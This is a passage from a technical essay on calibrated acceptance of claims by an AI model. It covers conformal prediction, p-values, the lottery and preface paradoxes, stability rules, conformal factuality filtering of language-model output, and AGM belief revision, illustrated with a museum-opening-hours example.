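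This answers Hacking's charge better than it helps the visitor, because the assistant's method never took the scaffolding into account. A Bayesian would update on the scaffolding, while a follower of Neyman would need a different rule with a known error rate for museums behind scaffolding.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik first proposed in 1998, produces a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) begins with a simple version, split conformal prediction, which uses a score for how badly a possible answer fits what the system has learned. The score can be almost anything, such as an error in minutes or one minus the probability a model gives the answer.

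Suppose the assistant wants to know on which day of the week a museum closes. There are eight possible answers, counting "never". Web pages disagree, so it scores each answer by the age in days of the newest page that gives it, or as infinite if no page does. For a 10% error rate, it proceeds as follows:

1. Take 99 museums whose closing day the staff have confirmed, and which the designer did not use in choosing the score.
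2. For each, compute the score of the true answer.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 400 days.
4. For a new museum, return every answer with a score of 400 or less.

With n examples and an error rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up. For 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, that is position 0.9 × 100 = 90.

The method relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the 100 museums, including the new one, is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy it. The score of the new museum's true answer is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the scores of the 100 true answers. The set includes that answer exactly when its score ranks from 1st to 90th, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability.

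The result is an accepted claim, such as "the museum closes on Monday or Tuesday", and 90% of such claims are true. The procedure does not assign a probability to this museum closing on Monday. Angelopoulos and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee holds even if the model is very poor and the examples are few. A poor score produces large sets, and a set with all eight answers amounts to an abstention.

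Exchangeability can easily fail. Large museums may be more likely to answer the phone, so the 99 confirmed cases may not resemble the small museums that users ask about.

### An average over cases

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose 80% of museums are large and well documented, and the sets contain the true answer for 97.5% of them. For the other 20%, they contain it only 60% of the time. The overall coverage rate is

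0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 78% + 12% = 90%

so the guarantee is satisfied, although a visitor to a small museum gets a wrong set four times in ten.

Differences in set size can hide the same problem. A user who wants a definite answer will act mainly on sets that contain only one answer. Suppose 70 of every 100 sets contain one answer, and the other 30 contain several, always including the right one. If 90 of the 100 sets include the right answer, then 60 of the 70 single answers are right, or about 86%. A user with a threshold of 0.9 who acts on all 70 would fall short of calibrated acceptance.

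An engineer can calibrate separately for groups chosen in advance, such as large and small museums. At a 10% error rate, each group needs at least nine examples. With only eight, the cut-off would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the set would have to include everything. The engineer cannot keep dividing the groups until every case has its own guarantee. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) note in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that earlier work showed no method can achieve full conditional coverage from a finite sample without further assumptions.

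The guarantee also averages over random draws of the 99 examples. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, cite a bound on how far the coverage rate for a fixed set of examples can be from its target. For independent data without ties, the expected gap is at most about 6 percentage points with 99 examples and half a point with 10,000.

### Why a p-value is not a credence

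Running the procedure at several error rates produces a graded quantity. Suppose that for one museum the newest page listing Monday is 35 days old, the newest page listing Tuesday is 520 days old, and no page gives any other answer.

| Error rate | Cut-off | Score at the cut-off | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50th smallest | 60 days | Monday |
| 10% | 90th smallest | 400 days | Monday |
| 5% | 95th smallest | 700 days | Monday, Tuesday |
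| 1% | 99th smallest | infinite | all eight answers |

The sets are nested: each contains the ones above it. Every answer therefore has an error rate at which it drops out, and Gui and colleagues define the set in these terms. For an answer with score s, let

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s) / (n + 1)

The set at error rate α contains every answer whose p, which statisticians call a p-value, is above α. If six of the 99 scores are at least 520, Tuesday's p-value is 7/100 = 0.07. If 61 of them are at least 35, Monday's p-value is 62/100 = 0.62.

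The p-value is compared with α, which is an error rate for a whole procedure. Despite its resemblance to the switching point at which a reasoner stops accepting a claim, the p-value does not measure that point, which depends on the odds on that single claim.

The p-values of competing answers need not sum to 1. If two of the calibration scores are infinite, each of the six unlisted answers has a p-value of 0.03, and the eight values sum to 0.87. At another museum, three pages less than 35 days old might name three different days. Each day would then have a p-value of at least 0.62, so the p-values would sum to at least 1.86.

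A p-value of 0.07 for Tuesday means that if Tuesday is the true closing day, there is a 7% chance of a score at least this large. It does not mean that Tuesday has a 7% chance of being the closing day. Ties aside, the true answer has a p-value of exactly 0.07 at about 100 of every 10,000 museums. If 300 false answers at those 10,000 museums also have that p-value, an answer with a p-value of 0.07 is true 25% of the time. If 9,900 do, it is true 1% of the time. The guarantee is the same in both cases because it depends only on the scores of true answers. Turning p-values into credences would also require a record of the false answers.

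### Revising the threshold after each error

Exchangeability fails when the world changes, for instance if many museums start opening every day in summer. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that revises its own error setting as results arrive. If α is the target error rate and αₜ the setting used in round t, the next setting is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

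where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a step size. With a target of 0.1 and Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which makes the next set more inclusive. A success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss.

The long-run error rate approaches the target whatever the data do. If the setting falls below 0, the set contains every answer, so the next round cannot be a miss and the setting rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next round must be a miss and the setting falls. The setting can therefore never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Since it moves by γ for every unit of difference between the target and the actual number of misses, that difference is bounded too. Starting from α₁, after T rounds the average error rate is within

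(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

of the target. For a start at 0.1, this is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and under 2 after 10,000. Foster and Vohra's forecaster had to randomise to achieve calibration against an adversary. This method need not, because it can always fall back on a set that is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the volatility of share prices, measured as the squared daily return. They examined 12 stocks and showed results for four where a fixed setting clearly failed. For example, the fixed method failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. Over two-year windows, the adaptive method's coverage rate stayed as close to 90% as it would if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of error.

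A predictor can meet the long-run guarantee with useless answers. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes for comparison a "trivial predictor" that ignores the data and outputs only infinite and empty sets. If it outputs nine infinite sets for every empty one, its coverage rate is exactly 90%, yet anyone who sees a set knows whether it is right, because infinite sets always contain the true value and empty sets never do. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, conclude that long-run coverage does not ensure informative sets or reliable coverage at any particular time.

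Enforcing the long-run rate too tightly can make individual sets worse. If errors are independent and have a 10% chance each, their number over a million rounds typically differs from 100,000 by about 300. The bound above allows a difference of only 181. To stay within it, the method must sometimes make its sets larger or smaller just to offset past luck, much as Seidenfeld's forecaster could announce 70% for a near-certain event to repair a record. Gui and colleagues found that a method can keep its average error rate within a constant multiple of 1/√T of the target on any data, and still match the order of accuracy of split conformal prediction when the data are independent draws from one population. They also found that guaranteeing a gap that shrinks faster than 1/√T reduces accuracy. Their method follows split conformal prediction and intervenes only when the running total of errors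 would otherwise break the limit.

Liang and colleagues instead assume that observations are independent but that their distribution may change. They measure how far coverage, given the past, is from the target at each time. Their algorithm updates its calibration examples when it detects drift. Dawid could not find a clear principle for when to drop a failing model, but Liang and colleagues prove that their procedure is nearly as accurate as any could be when the scoring function comes from separate data.

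### Who should prefer a set to a probability

Kiyani and colleagues prove that prediction sets suit decision-makers who want a payoff they can count on with probability 1 − α, which financial analysts call the value at risk. Given a set with an error rate below one half, such a person should choose the action whose worst payoff over the answers in the set is highest. Calibrated probabilities suit people who want the highest expected payoff.

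The difference is visible in part of the payoff table that they used for chest X-rays.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of being healthy and a 20% chance of having COVID-19. Doing nothing has the highest expected payoff, 8, against 4.8 for more tests. But a prediction set with a 10% error rate has to include both conditions. The worst payoff is then 0 for doing nothing and 4 for more tests, so a cautious doctor, who compares worst cases, orders tests.

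In their experiment, a policy that maximised expected payoff chose no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. With α = 0.02, their method reduced this to below 10% and gave up less than 5% of the average payoff. On film recommendations with α = 0.05, it made 75% fewer serious mistakes and gave up 15% of the average payoff. These comparisons mainly show the effect of pursuing different goals. A doctor with accurate probabilities could also follow the cautious policy, but a doctor with only the set cannot work out which action has the highest expected payoff.

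Kiyani and colleagues prove that a cautious user loses nothing by seeing only a set, provided the designer built it for that user's payoffs and error rate. The best sets for this purpose need not be nested, so they do not always yield a p-value. Calibrated probabilities are more versatile, because *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* shows that every user who maximises expected payoff can trust them. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one report could similarly serve many cautious users. Their method computes its sets from a model's estimated probabilities, which the system stores but does not show to the user. Better estimates lead to better payoffs, and calibration on known cases protects the coverage rate even if the estimates are wrong.

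Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, criticise the cautious rule because it ignores everything outside the set, where a rare outcome may be disastrous. They look for the action with the lowest expected loss in the worst case that the coverage rate allows. For each action, that loss is

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

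where the second term counts only if it is positive. Suppose the assistant's set, with a 5% error rate, contains only "open on Monday". Booking a coach gains 1 if the museum is open and loses L if it is closed. Kiyani's rule says to book however large L is. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, the worst-case loss from booking is −1 + 0.05 × (L + 1), so the assistant should book only if L is below 19. That is the same decision as a credence of 0.95 would give, since L/(1 + L) is 0.95 when L is 19. The coverage rate has taken the place of a credence.

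That substitution is sound only if the 95% holds for this museum. Wang and Dobriban derive their rule for sets that have the stated coverage rate in every kind of case, but their practical algorithm guarantees only the average rate. In their experiments on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical decisions, the algorithm still made fewer critical mistakes than the cautious rule, especially when errors outside the set led to large losses. But if the average includes a group of small museums with 60% coverage, an assistant that books coaches to them at L = 15 loses an average of 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 = 5.4 per booking.

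## Combining accepted claims

A visitor planning a day out relies on several of the assistant's claims at once, and an error rate for single claims does not determine how often several are all true. The problem is easiest to see with the Lockean rule, which accepts a claim exactly when its credence exceeds a fixed threshold. Douven and Rott's *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs* lists proposed thresholds from about 0.62 to 0.99, including Kyburg's 0.9 and the epistemologist Richard Foley's 0.99.

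The rule works well when applied to one claim at a time. If the credences are calibrated, its acceptances are calibrated at the threshold. When it accepts a claim, it also accepts anything that follows from that claim alone, because a consequence is at least as probable as the claim itself. Problems arise when a conclusion needs several premises.

### A thousand tickets

Kyburg published the standard example, the lottery paradox, in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each claim "ticket n loses" has a probability of 0.999, so a reasoner who follows the Lockean rule with a threshold of 0.99 accepts all 1,000 of them. The reasoner also accepts "some ticket wins", which is certain. These 1,001 claims cannot all be true. If the reasoner combined the first 1,000, they would accept both "no ticket wins" and its negation. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a reasoner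 who accepted all logical consequences would accept every claim.

The list does very well by the measure of calibrated acceptance, though, because 1,000 of its 1,001 claims are true. If accepting a true claim adds 0.01 to the score and accepting a false one subtracts 0.99, the list scores 10 − 0.99 = 9.01. A cautious reasoner who accepted only "some ticket wins" would score 0.01.

On lottery claims taken by themselves, a policy can be calibrated at 0.99 or jointly consistent, but not both. To be jointly consistent, its accepted claims must be able to all be true together, so it must withhold at least one of the 1,001. The winning ticket can't be predicted before the draw, so over many lotteries the withheld claims are true at least 99.9% of the time, but calibrated acceptance at 0.99 requires them to be true at most 99% of the time.

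With a high acceptance threshold, only a large set of accepted claims can be inconsistent. For a set of claims to be inconsistent, their probabilities of being false must sum to at least 1. If each probability is below 0.01, that takes at least 101 claims. An assistant that accepts only a few claims at a high threshold will therefore never contradict itself, but one that writes long reports might.

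### A hundred careful sentences

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who has checked and believes every sentence in a book, yet writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. This is the preface paradox, which arises without a lottery. If a report makes 100 claims, each with a probability of 0.99, and the errors are independent, the probability that all the claims are true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. At any acceptance threshold below 0.63, the author should accept each claim and also accept that at least one is false.

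The figure of 0.37 depends heavily on independence.

| How the errors are related | Probability that all 100 claims are true |
|---|---|
| Exactly one claim is false in every report | 0 |
| Independent | 0.37 |
| Ten independent sources, each right or wrong about all ten of its claims | 0.90 |
| All 100 claims are true or false together | 0.99 |

The top row is a lottery with 100 tickets. In every row, reports contain one false claim on average, so an evaluator who checked claims one by one would find 99% accuracy in all four cases. But the chance that the whole report is right differs greatly between rows, which matters to a reader who needs every claim to be true.

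### What to give up

The two paradoxes set three principles against each other:

- A high enough probability, short of certainty, is sufficient for acceptance.
- A reasoner who accepts two claims should also accept their conjunction. This is the part of closure that causes the trouble.
- A reasoner should never accept a contradiction.

Kyburg and Foley give up the second. They let the author accept every sentence without accepting the book as a whole, which keeps acceptance calibrated. *Reasoning without the Conjunction Closure* illustrates how odd this can sound: a speaker believes that he will have a free afternoon tomorrow and believes that the weather will be good, but denies believing the conjunction. The most popular objection to the position is that it makes deductive reasoning impossible or too difficult, since most arguments combine premises.

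That objection is too strong for short arguments. The probability that several premises are all true is at least 1 minus the sum of their probabilities of being false. Five premises above 0.99 therefore support a conclusion above 0.95, no matter how their errors are related. But if the assistant adds that conclusion to its list like any other claim and later uses it as a premise, the list no longer shows how much risk of error has accumulated. To track that risk, the assistant has to record which claims each conclusion came from or lower its confidence in the conclusion, which amounts to grading it.

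Another option is to reject the first principle and require credence 1 for belief. A conjunction of certain claims is itself certain, so closure follows. But people would then believe almost nothing, because they are certain of almost nothing. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* examines, and rejects, a version by the philosopher Roger Clarke that avoids this result. In Clarke's version, a person's credence in a claim can be 1 in one context and lower in another, on the same evidence. The assistant might be certain that the museum opens on Mondays while planning a walk, but less than certain once somebody mentions a coach.

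Clarke's reasoner can use ordinary logic within a context, but the view is awkward for calibration. If one in a hundred of the claims the assistant treats as certain is false, its credences in those claims are overconfident by 0.01, and a single false claim at credence 1 receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. A defender can reply that the context changes when the stakes are that high, but then something must determine how far the assistant's credence drops when the coach comes up, and a list of claims at credence 1 does not contain that information.

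In *The Lockean Thesis*, Silva mentions another difficulty for the first principle, the problem of merely statistical evidence. The size of the lottery may be the only reason to think that a given ticket lost, and many philosophers doubt that probability alone, however high, can justify outright belief.

### Claims that survive any compatible evidence

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed in 2013 to keep closure and consistency and to ask for more than high probability. His stability rule accepts claims whose probability stays high whatever else the reasoner might learn. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, gives the definition for a finite set of possibilities and a threshold t of at least 0.5. A claim S is stable if

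P(S given E) > t

for every piece of evidence E that has a positive probability and is logically compatible with S. Stable claims are nested, each one implying the next, so there is always a strongest. The rule accepts that claim and everything that follows from it. The resulting list is consistent and closed, and everything on it has a credence above t.

One does not have to try every possible E. The most damaging evidence compatible with S leaves open only the least likely possibility in S and everything outside S. If m is the probability of that least likely possibility and r is the total probability outside S, then S keeps a probability of m / (m + r), which exceeds t exactly when

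r < m × (1 − t) / t

Suppose t is 0.8, so r must be less than a quarter of m. An assistant is working out which day a museum is closed, and gives Monday 0.60, Tuesday 0.35 and Wednesday 0.05. "Monday or Tuesday" is stable, because 0.05 is less than a quarter of 0.35. If the assistant learns that the museum is open on Mondays, Tuesday still has a probability of 0.35/0.40 = 0.875. If Tuesday were instead 0.30 and Wednesday 0.10, "Monday or Tuesday" would still have a probability of 0.90, but ruling out Monday would reduce it to 0.75, which is below t. The claim would therefore not be stable, and the assistant would accept only what is certain.

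In a fair lottery, the rule never accepts an informative claim. Every ticket is equally likely to win, so whichever tickets a claim rules out, r is at least as large as m and the test fails. In terms of evidence, "ticket 1 loses" has a probability of 0.999, but a reasoner who learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2 should lower it to 0.5. The paradox disappears because the reasoner takes no position on any ticket, but withholding 1,000 claims that are true 99.9% of the time is the calibration failure described above.

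Whether the rule accepts a claim also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. If the only two are "ticket 1 wins" and "ticket 1 loses", the second is stable at any threshold below 0.999, and the rule accepts it. Even irrelevant details can change the result. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.9 that the museum opens on Mondays, with t = 0.8. With two possibilities, open and closed, it accepts "open". Now suppose it also considers which of 20 equally likely volunteers is on the desk rota, which has nothing to do with the opening hours. "Open" then consists of 20 possibilities at 0.045 each, while "closed" still has a total of 0.10, far above the limit of a quarter of 0.045. The assistant must therefore drop the claim, although its credence in it is still 0.9.

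A more permissive version of Leitgeb's theory lets the reasoner choose among the stable claims. Mierzewski explains that this is equivalent to a Lockean rule whose threshold is the probability of a stable claim. Thorn argues against closure but grants that Leitgeb has shown it can coexist with a Lockean principle. Under such a rule, the threshold comes from the reasoner's credences, which is a difficulty for a decision-maker, because the threshold for booking a coach depends on what there is to gain and lose. In the fair lottery, only a threshold of 1 works.

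The table shows how often a closed list contains at least one claim with a probability below 1 under each rule. Douven and Rott report these figures for three and four possibilities, assuming that every assignment of probabilities is equally likely. The table includes Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly's odds-threshold rule, which discards every possibility that is much less likely than the most likely one (less than a quarter as likely, at t = 0.8) and accepts whatever follows from the rest.

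| Rule | Three possibilities, t = 0.8 | Three, t = 0.9 | Four, t = 0.8 | Four, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockean | 84% | 51% | 99% | 78% |
| Odds-threshold | 67% | 39% | 82% | 54% |
| Stability | 41% | 18% | 37% | 16% |

The stability rule does worse with four possibilities than with three, while the other two rules do better. Rott had already argued in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. Random probabilities exaggerate the problem for a reasoner with good evidence, whose credence is usually concentrated on a few possibilities. But real reasoners distinguish far more than four possibilities.

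The odds-threshold rule accepts more claims, but it can accept claims that are probably false. If Monday has a probability of 0.44 and the seven other answers have 0.08 each, the rule discards all seven at t = 0.8 and accepts Monday. Stability at least guarantees that each accepted claim has a probability above the threshold.

### Filtering a machine-written report

A language model that writes a long answer faces the same problem as the author in Makinson's preface paradox. Suppose the model writes 40 sentences about a city's museums, and a checker accepts only sentences that are 97% likely to be true. If the errors are independent, the whole answer has only about a 30% chance of containing no errors.

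Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied conformal prediction to the whole text instead of to each sentence. For a 10% error rate and 99 calibration reports, the method works like this:

1. Split each report into separate claims, and give each claim a score for how likely it seems to be true.
2. Have people check every claim, and note the highest score that any false claim in the report received. A cut-off at that score would have removed every falsehood.
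3. Sort the 99 noted scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off. A report with no false claims counts as lowest.
4. In a new report, delete every claim that does not score above the cut-off, and merge the rest into a text.

If the new report is exchangeable with the 99 calibration reports, the probability that everything left in it is true is at least 90%. This holds even if errors within a report are dependent, because the calibration uses whole reports, which already include any such dependence. The method also restores closure within a single report. If all the remaining claims are true, so is everything that follows from them, which means a reader can combine them without adding risk.

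To score each claim, Mohri and Hashimoto had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer the same prompt five more times and counted how many of the new answers repeated the claim. They tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three datasets and themselves checked the claims. Filtering raised the share of GPT-4's short biographies with no false claims from about a quarter to about 80%, and removed around half of the claims. For example, it removed the date of birth and award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept his newspaper, books and teaching. On questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share by about the same amount and removed a tenth of the claims.

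They also tried a weaker guarantee that requires only a chosen share of the remaining claims to be true. It kept few additional claims.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and filtering deletes less from a model that makes fewer false claims. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) reports that how much text survives depends on the number of false claims in the original and the quality of the scores. Later experiments have found serious weaknesses. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that received a reference text containing the answer. At high targets, the filter often deleted so much that the result was empty or useless. The usual measure counts an empty text as a success because it contains no false claims. If 40 of 100 filtered reports are empty and 50 of the other 60 are entirely true,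 the filter meets a 90% target, but only 83% of the non-empty reports are entirely true.

The guarantee also failed when the calibration data did not match the reports. When the cut-off was based on Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 answers, texts from a small open model fell short of the target, most of all in mathematics. Chen and colleagues then replaced some of the true claims with plausible falsehoods, and the share of fully correct texts dropped sharply. Adding enough of these falsehoods to the calibration data brought the share back to the target but left many more texts empty.

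In one of their comparisons, a language model scored the claims, and numerical scores consistently worked better than yes-or-no verdicts. A filter therefore benefits from graded confidence even though the reader of the filtered report sees only the accepted claims. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did at least as well as the language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

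Several later methods still require every remaining claim to be true but set the cut-off differently. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) predicts a cut-off from each prompt's wording and corrects the prediction with separate calibration data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes 2024 work by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee to subgroups of prompts, so good results on easy topics cannot make up for bad ones on hard topics.

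Deleting claims one at a time can also break a chain of reasoning by removing a step but keeping the true conclusion it supported. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a remedy called coherent factuality, which uses a graph of how claims depend on each other and keeps a claim only if the claims it rests on are kept too. The proof that this works assumes that the graph is correct, but in practice the true dependencies may be unknown.

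### What a store of credences needs

A reasoner who uses credences avoids the lottery paradox. They can assign 0.999 to each claim that "ticket n loses" and 0 to "no ticket wins", and need not classify any of these claims as accepted. They can treat the preface paradox the same way, assigning 0.99 to each sentence and perhaps 0.37 to the claim that the whole book is correct.

Separate credences in individual claims do not determine the probability that all of them are true. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.9 that the museum is open and 0.9 that the café next door is open, and a tour that needs both gains 3 if they are open and loses 17 otherwise. Booking is worthwhile on average only if the probability that both are open is above 0.85. Given the two credences, that probability could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9. If the two are independent, it is 0.81, and booking loses 0.8 on average.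 If they close on exactly the same days, it is 0.9, and booking gains 1 on average. To decide, the assistant needs a joint probability, which here is its credence that both are open.

No system can store a joint probability for every combination of a large number of claims. One hundred yes-or-no claims have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Douven and Rott quote an estimate that a person eventually has about a million pieces of knowledge, which would allow roughly 10 to the power of 301,030 possibilities if they were logically independent. A practical system therefore has to assume some structure. For example, if claims come from ten independent sources, and each source is either right about everything it reports or wrong about everything, ten probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of every combination. An assistant that keeps a list of accepted claims can store the same structure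 by recording each claim's source.

Filtering avoids joint probabilities by directly measuring the chance that all the claims in a single report are correct. That figure does not apply to other combinations of claims, such as those in several reports taken together. If two reports each have a 90% chance of being free of errors, the chance that both are could be as low as 80%. For ten such reports, it could be as low as zero.

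## Revising accepted claims and revising probabilities

A well-calibrated list of accepted claims can become badly calibrated when new evidence arrives. AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, is the best-known counterpart of conditionalization for such lists. An assistant that revises its list by AGM does not always accept the claims it would have accepted by updating credences.

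### The AGM theory

AGM describes three kinds of change, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains. Expansion adds a claim and everything that then follows. Contraction removes a claim, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest. Revision adds a claim and removes whatever contradicts it, so revising by a claim amounts to contracting by its negation and then expanding by the claim itself. Revision has six basic postulates:

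- Closure: the new list contains everything that follows from it.
- Success: the new list contains the new claim.
- Inclusion: the new list contains only what follows from the old list together with the new claim.
- Preservation (also called Vacuity): if the new claim is compatible with the old list, the reasoner keeps everything on the old list.
- Consistency: the new list is consistent unless the new claim contradicts itself.
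- Extensionality: logically equivalent claims lead to the same new list.

Two supplementary postulates extend Inclusion and Preservation to evidence that has two parts.

Success is the most controversial of the six because it requires a reasoner to accept whatever it is told. An assistant can soften this by taking "a visitor reported a locked door" as its evidence instead of "the museum was closed". Contraction also has a disputed postulate, Recovery, under which removing a claim and then adding it back restores the original list. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had a child. A reliable source then confirms that she did. Under Recovery, the reader must again believe that she had a son and a daughter, although the only support for that was the novel.

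The AGM postulates don't determine which claims to drop. The reasoner also needs an ordering of the possibilities from most to least plausible, with ties allowed. To revise, the reasoner discards every possibility the evidence rules out and accepts whatever is true in all the most plausible ones that remain. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that revising this way is equivalent to satisfying all eight postulates. One can also order the claims themselves by how reluctantly the reasoner would give them up, which Gärdenfors called entrenchment. He suggested that laws of nature should generally be more entrenched than single facts.

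The ordering contains information that the list lacks. Suppose a museum closes on exactly one day, either Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and two assistants apply the Lockean rule with a threshold of 0.75.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Accepted now | Accepted after "not Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Monday | Tuesday (0.80) |
| Assistant B | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Monday | Wednesday (0.80) |

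The two assistants' lists are now identical, but they should differ once a visitor finds the museum open on a Monday. A rule that uses only the current list and the new evidence cannot give both assistants the right result. Each assistant needs a revision plan, which specifies what the assistant would accept after each possible piece of evidence. A plausibility ordering stores such a plan compactly. Assistant A's order would be Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, and assistant B's would be Monday, Wednesday, Tuesday.

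### Tracking

Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, define what it means for a revision plan to agree with a reasoner's credences. The reasoner can apply its acceptance rule and then revise the resulting list, or it can update its credences by conditionalization and then apply the acceptance rule. Revision tracks conditionalization if both routes always lead to the same list:

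revise(accept(credences), E) = accept(credences updated on E)

for all credences and all evidence E that has a probability above 0. A reasoner whose revisions track can forget its credences after forming its list and plan, and still accept exactly what it would have accepted by keeping them.

AGM can fail to track the probabilities by accepting too much. Suppose the assistant's credences about which day the museum closes are 0.45 for Monday, 0.35 for Tuesday and 0.20 for Wednesday. At a threshold of 0.75, it accepts "Monday or Tuesday", which has a probability of 0.80. It then learns that the museum does not close on Mondays. This is compatible with what it has accepted, so under Preservation it keeps "Monday or Tuesday" and concludes that the museum closes on Tuesdays. But Tuesday's probability is now only 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64. If the credences are calibrated, such conclusions will be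 right about 64% of the time, less than the 75% needed for calibrated acceptance at this threshold.

An AGM reasoner can also accept too little. Mierzewski (2018), in *Probabilistic Stability*, gives the example of an urn in which either 30% or 70% of the marbles are black, with even odds. Someone draws ten marbles, replacing each one, and four are black. The probability that the urn is 30% black is now about 0.85. Under Leitgeb's stability rule, a reasoner accepts claims that stay probable on any compatible evidence, so a reasoner with a threshold of 0.5 should accept that the urn is 30% black. But the AGM plausibility ordering derived from the same rule ranks "30% black, four black marbles drawn" and "70% black, four black marbles drawn" equally, so the AGM reasoner stays undecided.

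### Why no AGM rule tracks

Lin and Kelly prove that these failures are unavoidable. Suppose a question has at least three possible answers, and the reasoner accepts whatever follows from its accepted claims. The theorem concerns acceptance rules that meet four conditions:

- The rule never accepts a contradiction.
- It is not too sceptical. For each answer, there is a whole region of possible credences, not just isolated points, in which the rule accepts that answer.
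- It is not too opinionated. There is also a region in which the strongest claim it accepts leaves several answers open, such as "Monday or Tuesday".
- If it accepts an answer, it still accepts that answer when the credences move in a straight line towards certainty in it.

No such rule can track conditionalization with revisions that satisfy both Inclusion and Preservation. This excludes AGM revision, which requires both.

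The conflict arises, for example, with credences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Suppose that when only two answers remain, the rule accepts one if it is more than twice as likely as the other, and otherwise accepts neither.

1. On learning "not Tuesday", the assistant should accept Monday, because 0.45 is more than twice 0.20. By Inclusion, Monday must follow from the old list and the evidence, so the old list already contained "Monday or Tuesday".
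2. On learning "not Monday", the assistant should accept neither remaining day, because 0.35 is less than twice 0.20. If the old list had left Tuesday open, Preservation would have led the assistant to accept Tuesday. So the old list must have contained "Monday".
3. On learning "not Wednesday", the assistant must keep "Monday", by Preservation. But 0.45 is less than twice 0.35, so it should accept neither remaining day.

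Lin and Kelly prove in general that a rule can avoid this contradiction only if it chooses between two answers at practically any odds, which makes it too opinionated.

Raising the threshold does not help. In a variant of one of their examples, the credences are 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, and the threshold is 0.75. The Lockean rule accepts "Monday or Tuesday" and "Monday or Wednesday", each at 0.76, and closure adds "Monday". Learning that the day is not Wednesday raises Monday's probability from 0.52 to 0.68, yet the assistant has to drop both "Monday" and "Monday or Wednesday", because "Monday or Wednesday" now has that same probability, which is below the threshold. A designer can prevent this by setting different thresholds for different claims, but the assistant may then fail to accept a claim that it would accept whether it learned E or not-E. With three or more possible answers, every choice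 of thresholds below 1 leads to at least one of these two problems.

Mierzewski found a more limited sense in which AGM agrees with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a reasoner has lost its credences and kept only its plausibility ordering. Of all the credences that would produce this ordering under the stability rule, it adopts the ones that spread probability most evenly (the maximum entropy distribution). If it updates those credences and applies the stability rule again, the result always satisfies the AGM postulates. AGM revision is then what a Bayesian would do after forgetting the exact numbers. This also explains why AGM revision fails to track Bayesian updating, since the real credences may be much less even.

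### Comparing odds

Lin and Kelly give up Preservation. In their example, you have two friends, Nogot and Havit, and you know that at most one of them owns a Ford. Nogot shows you car keys and a driving licence, so you accept that one of the two owns a Ford. You then learn that Nogot was only pretending. Under Preservation, you would conclude that Havit owns a Ford, although you never had much reason to think so. Lin and Kelly think you should instead stop accepting that either of them owns one.

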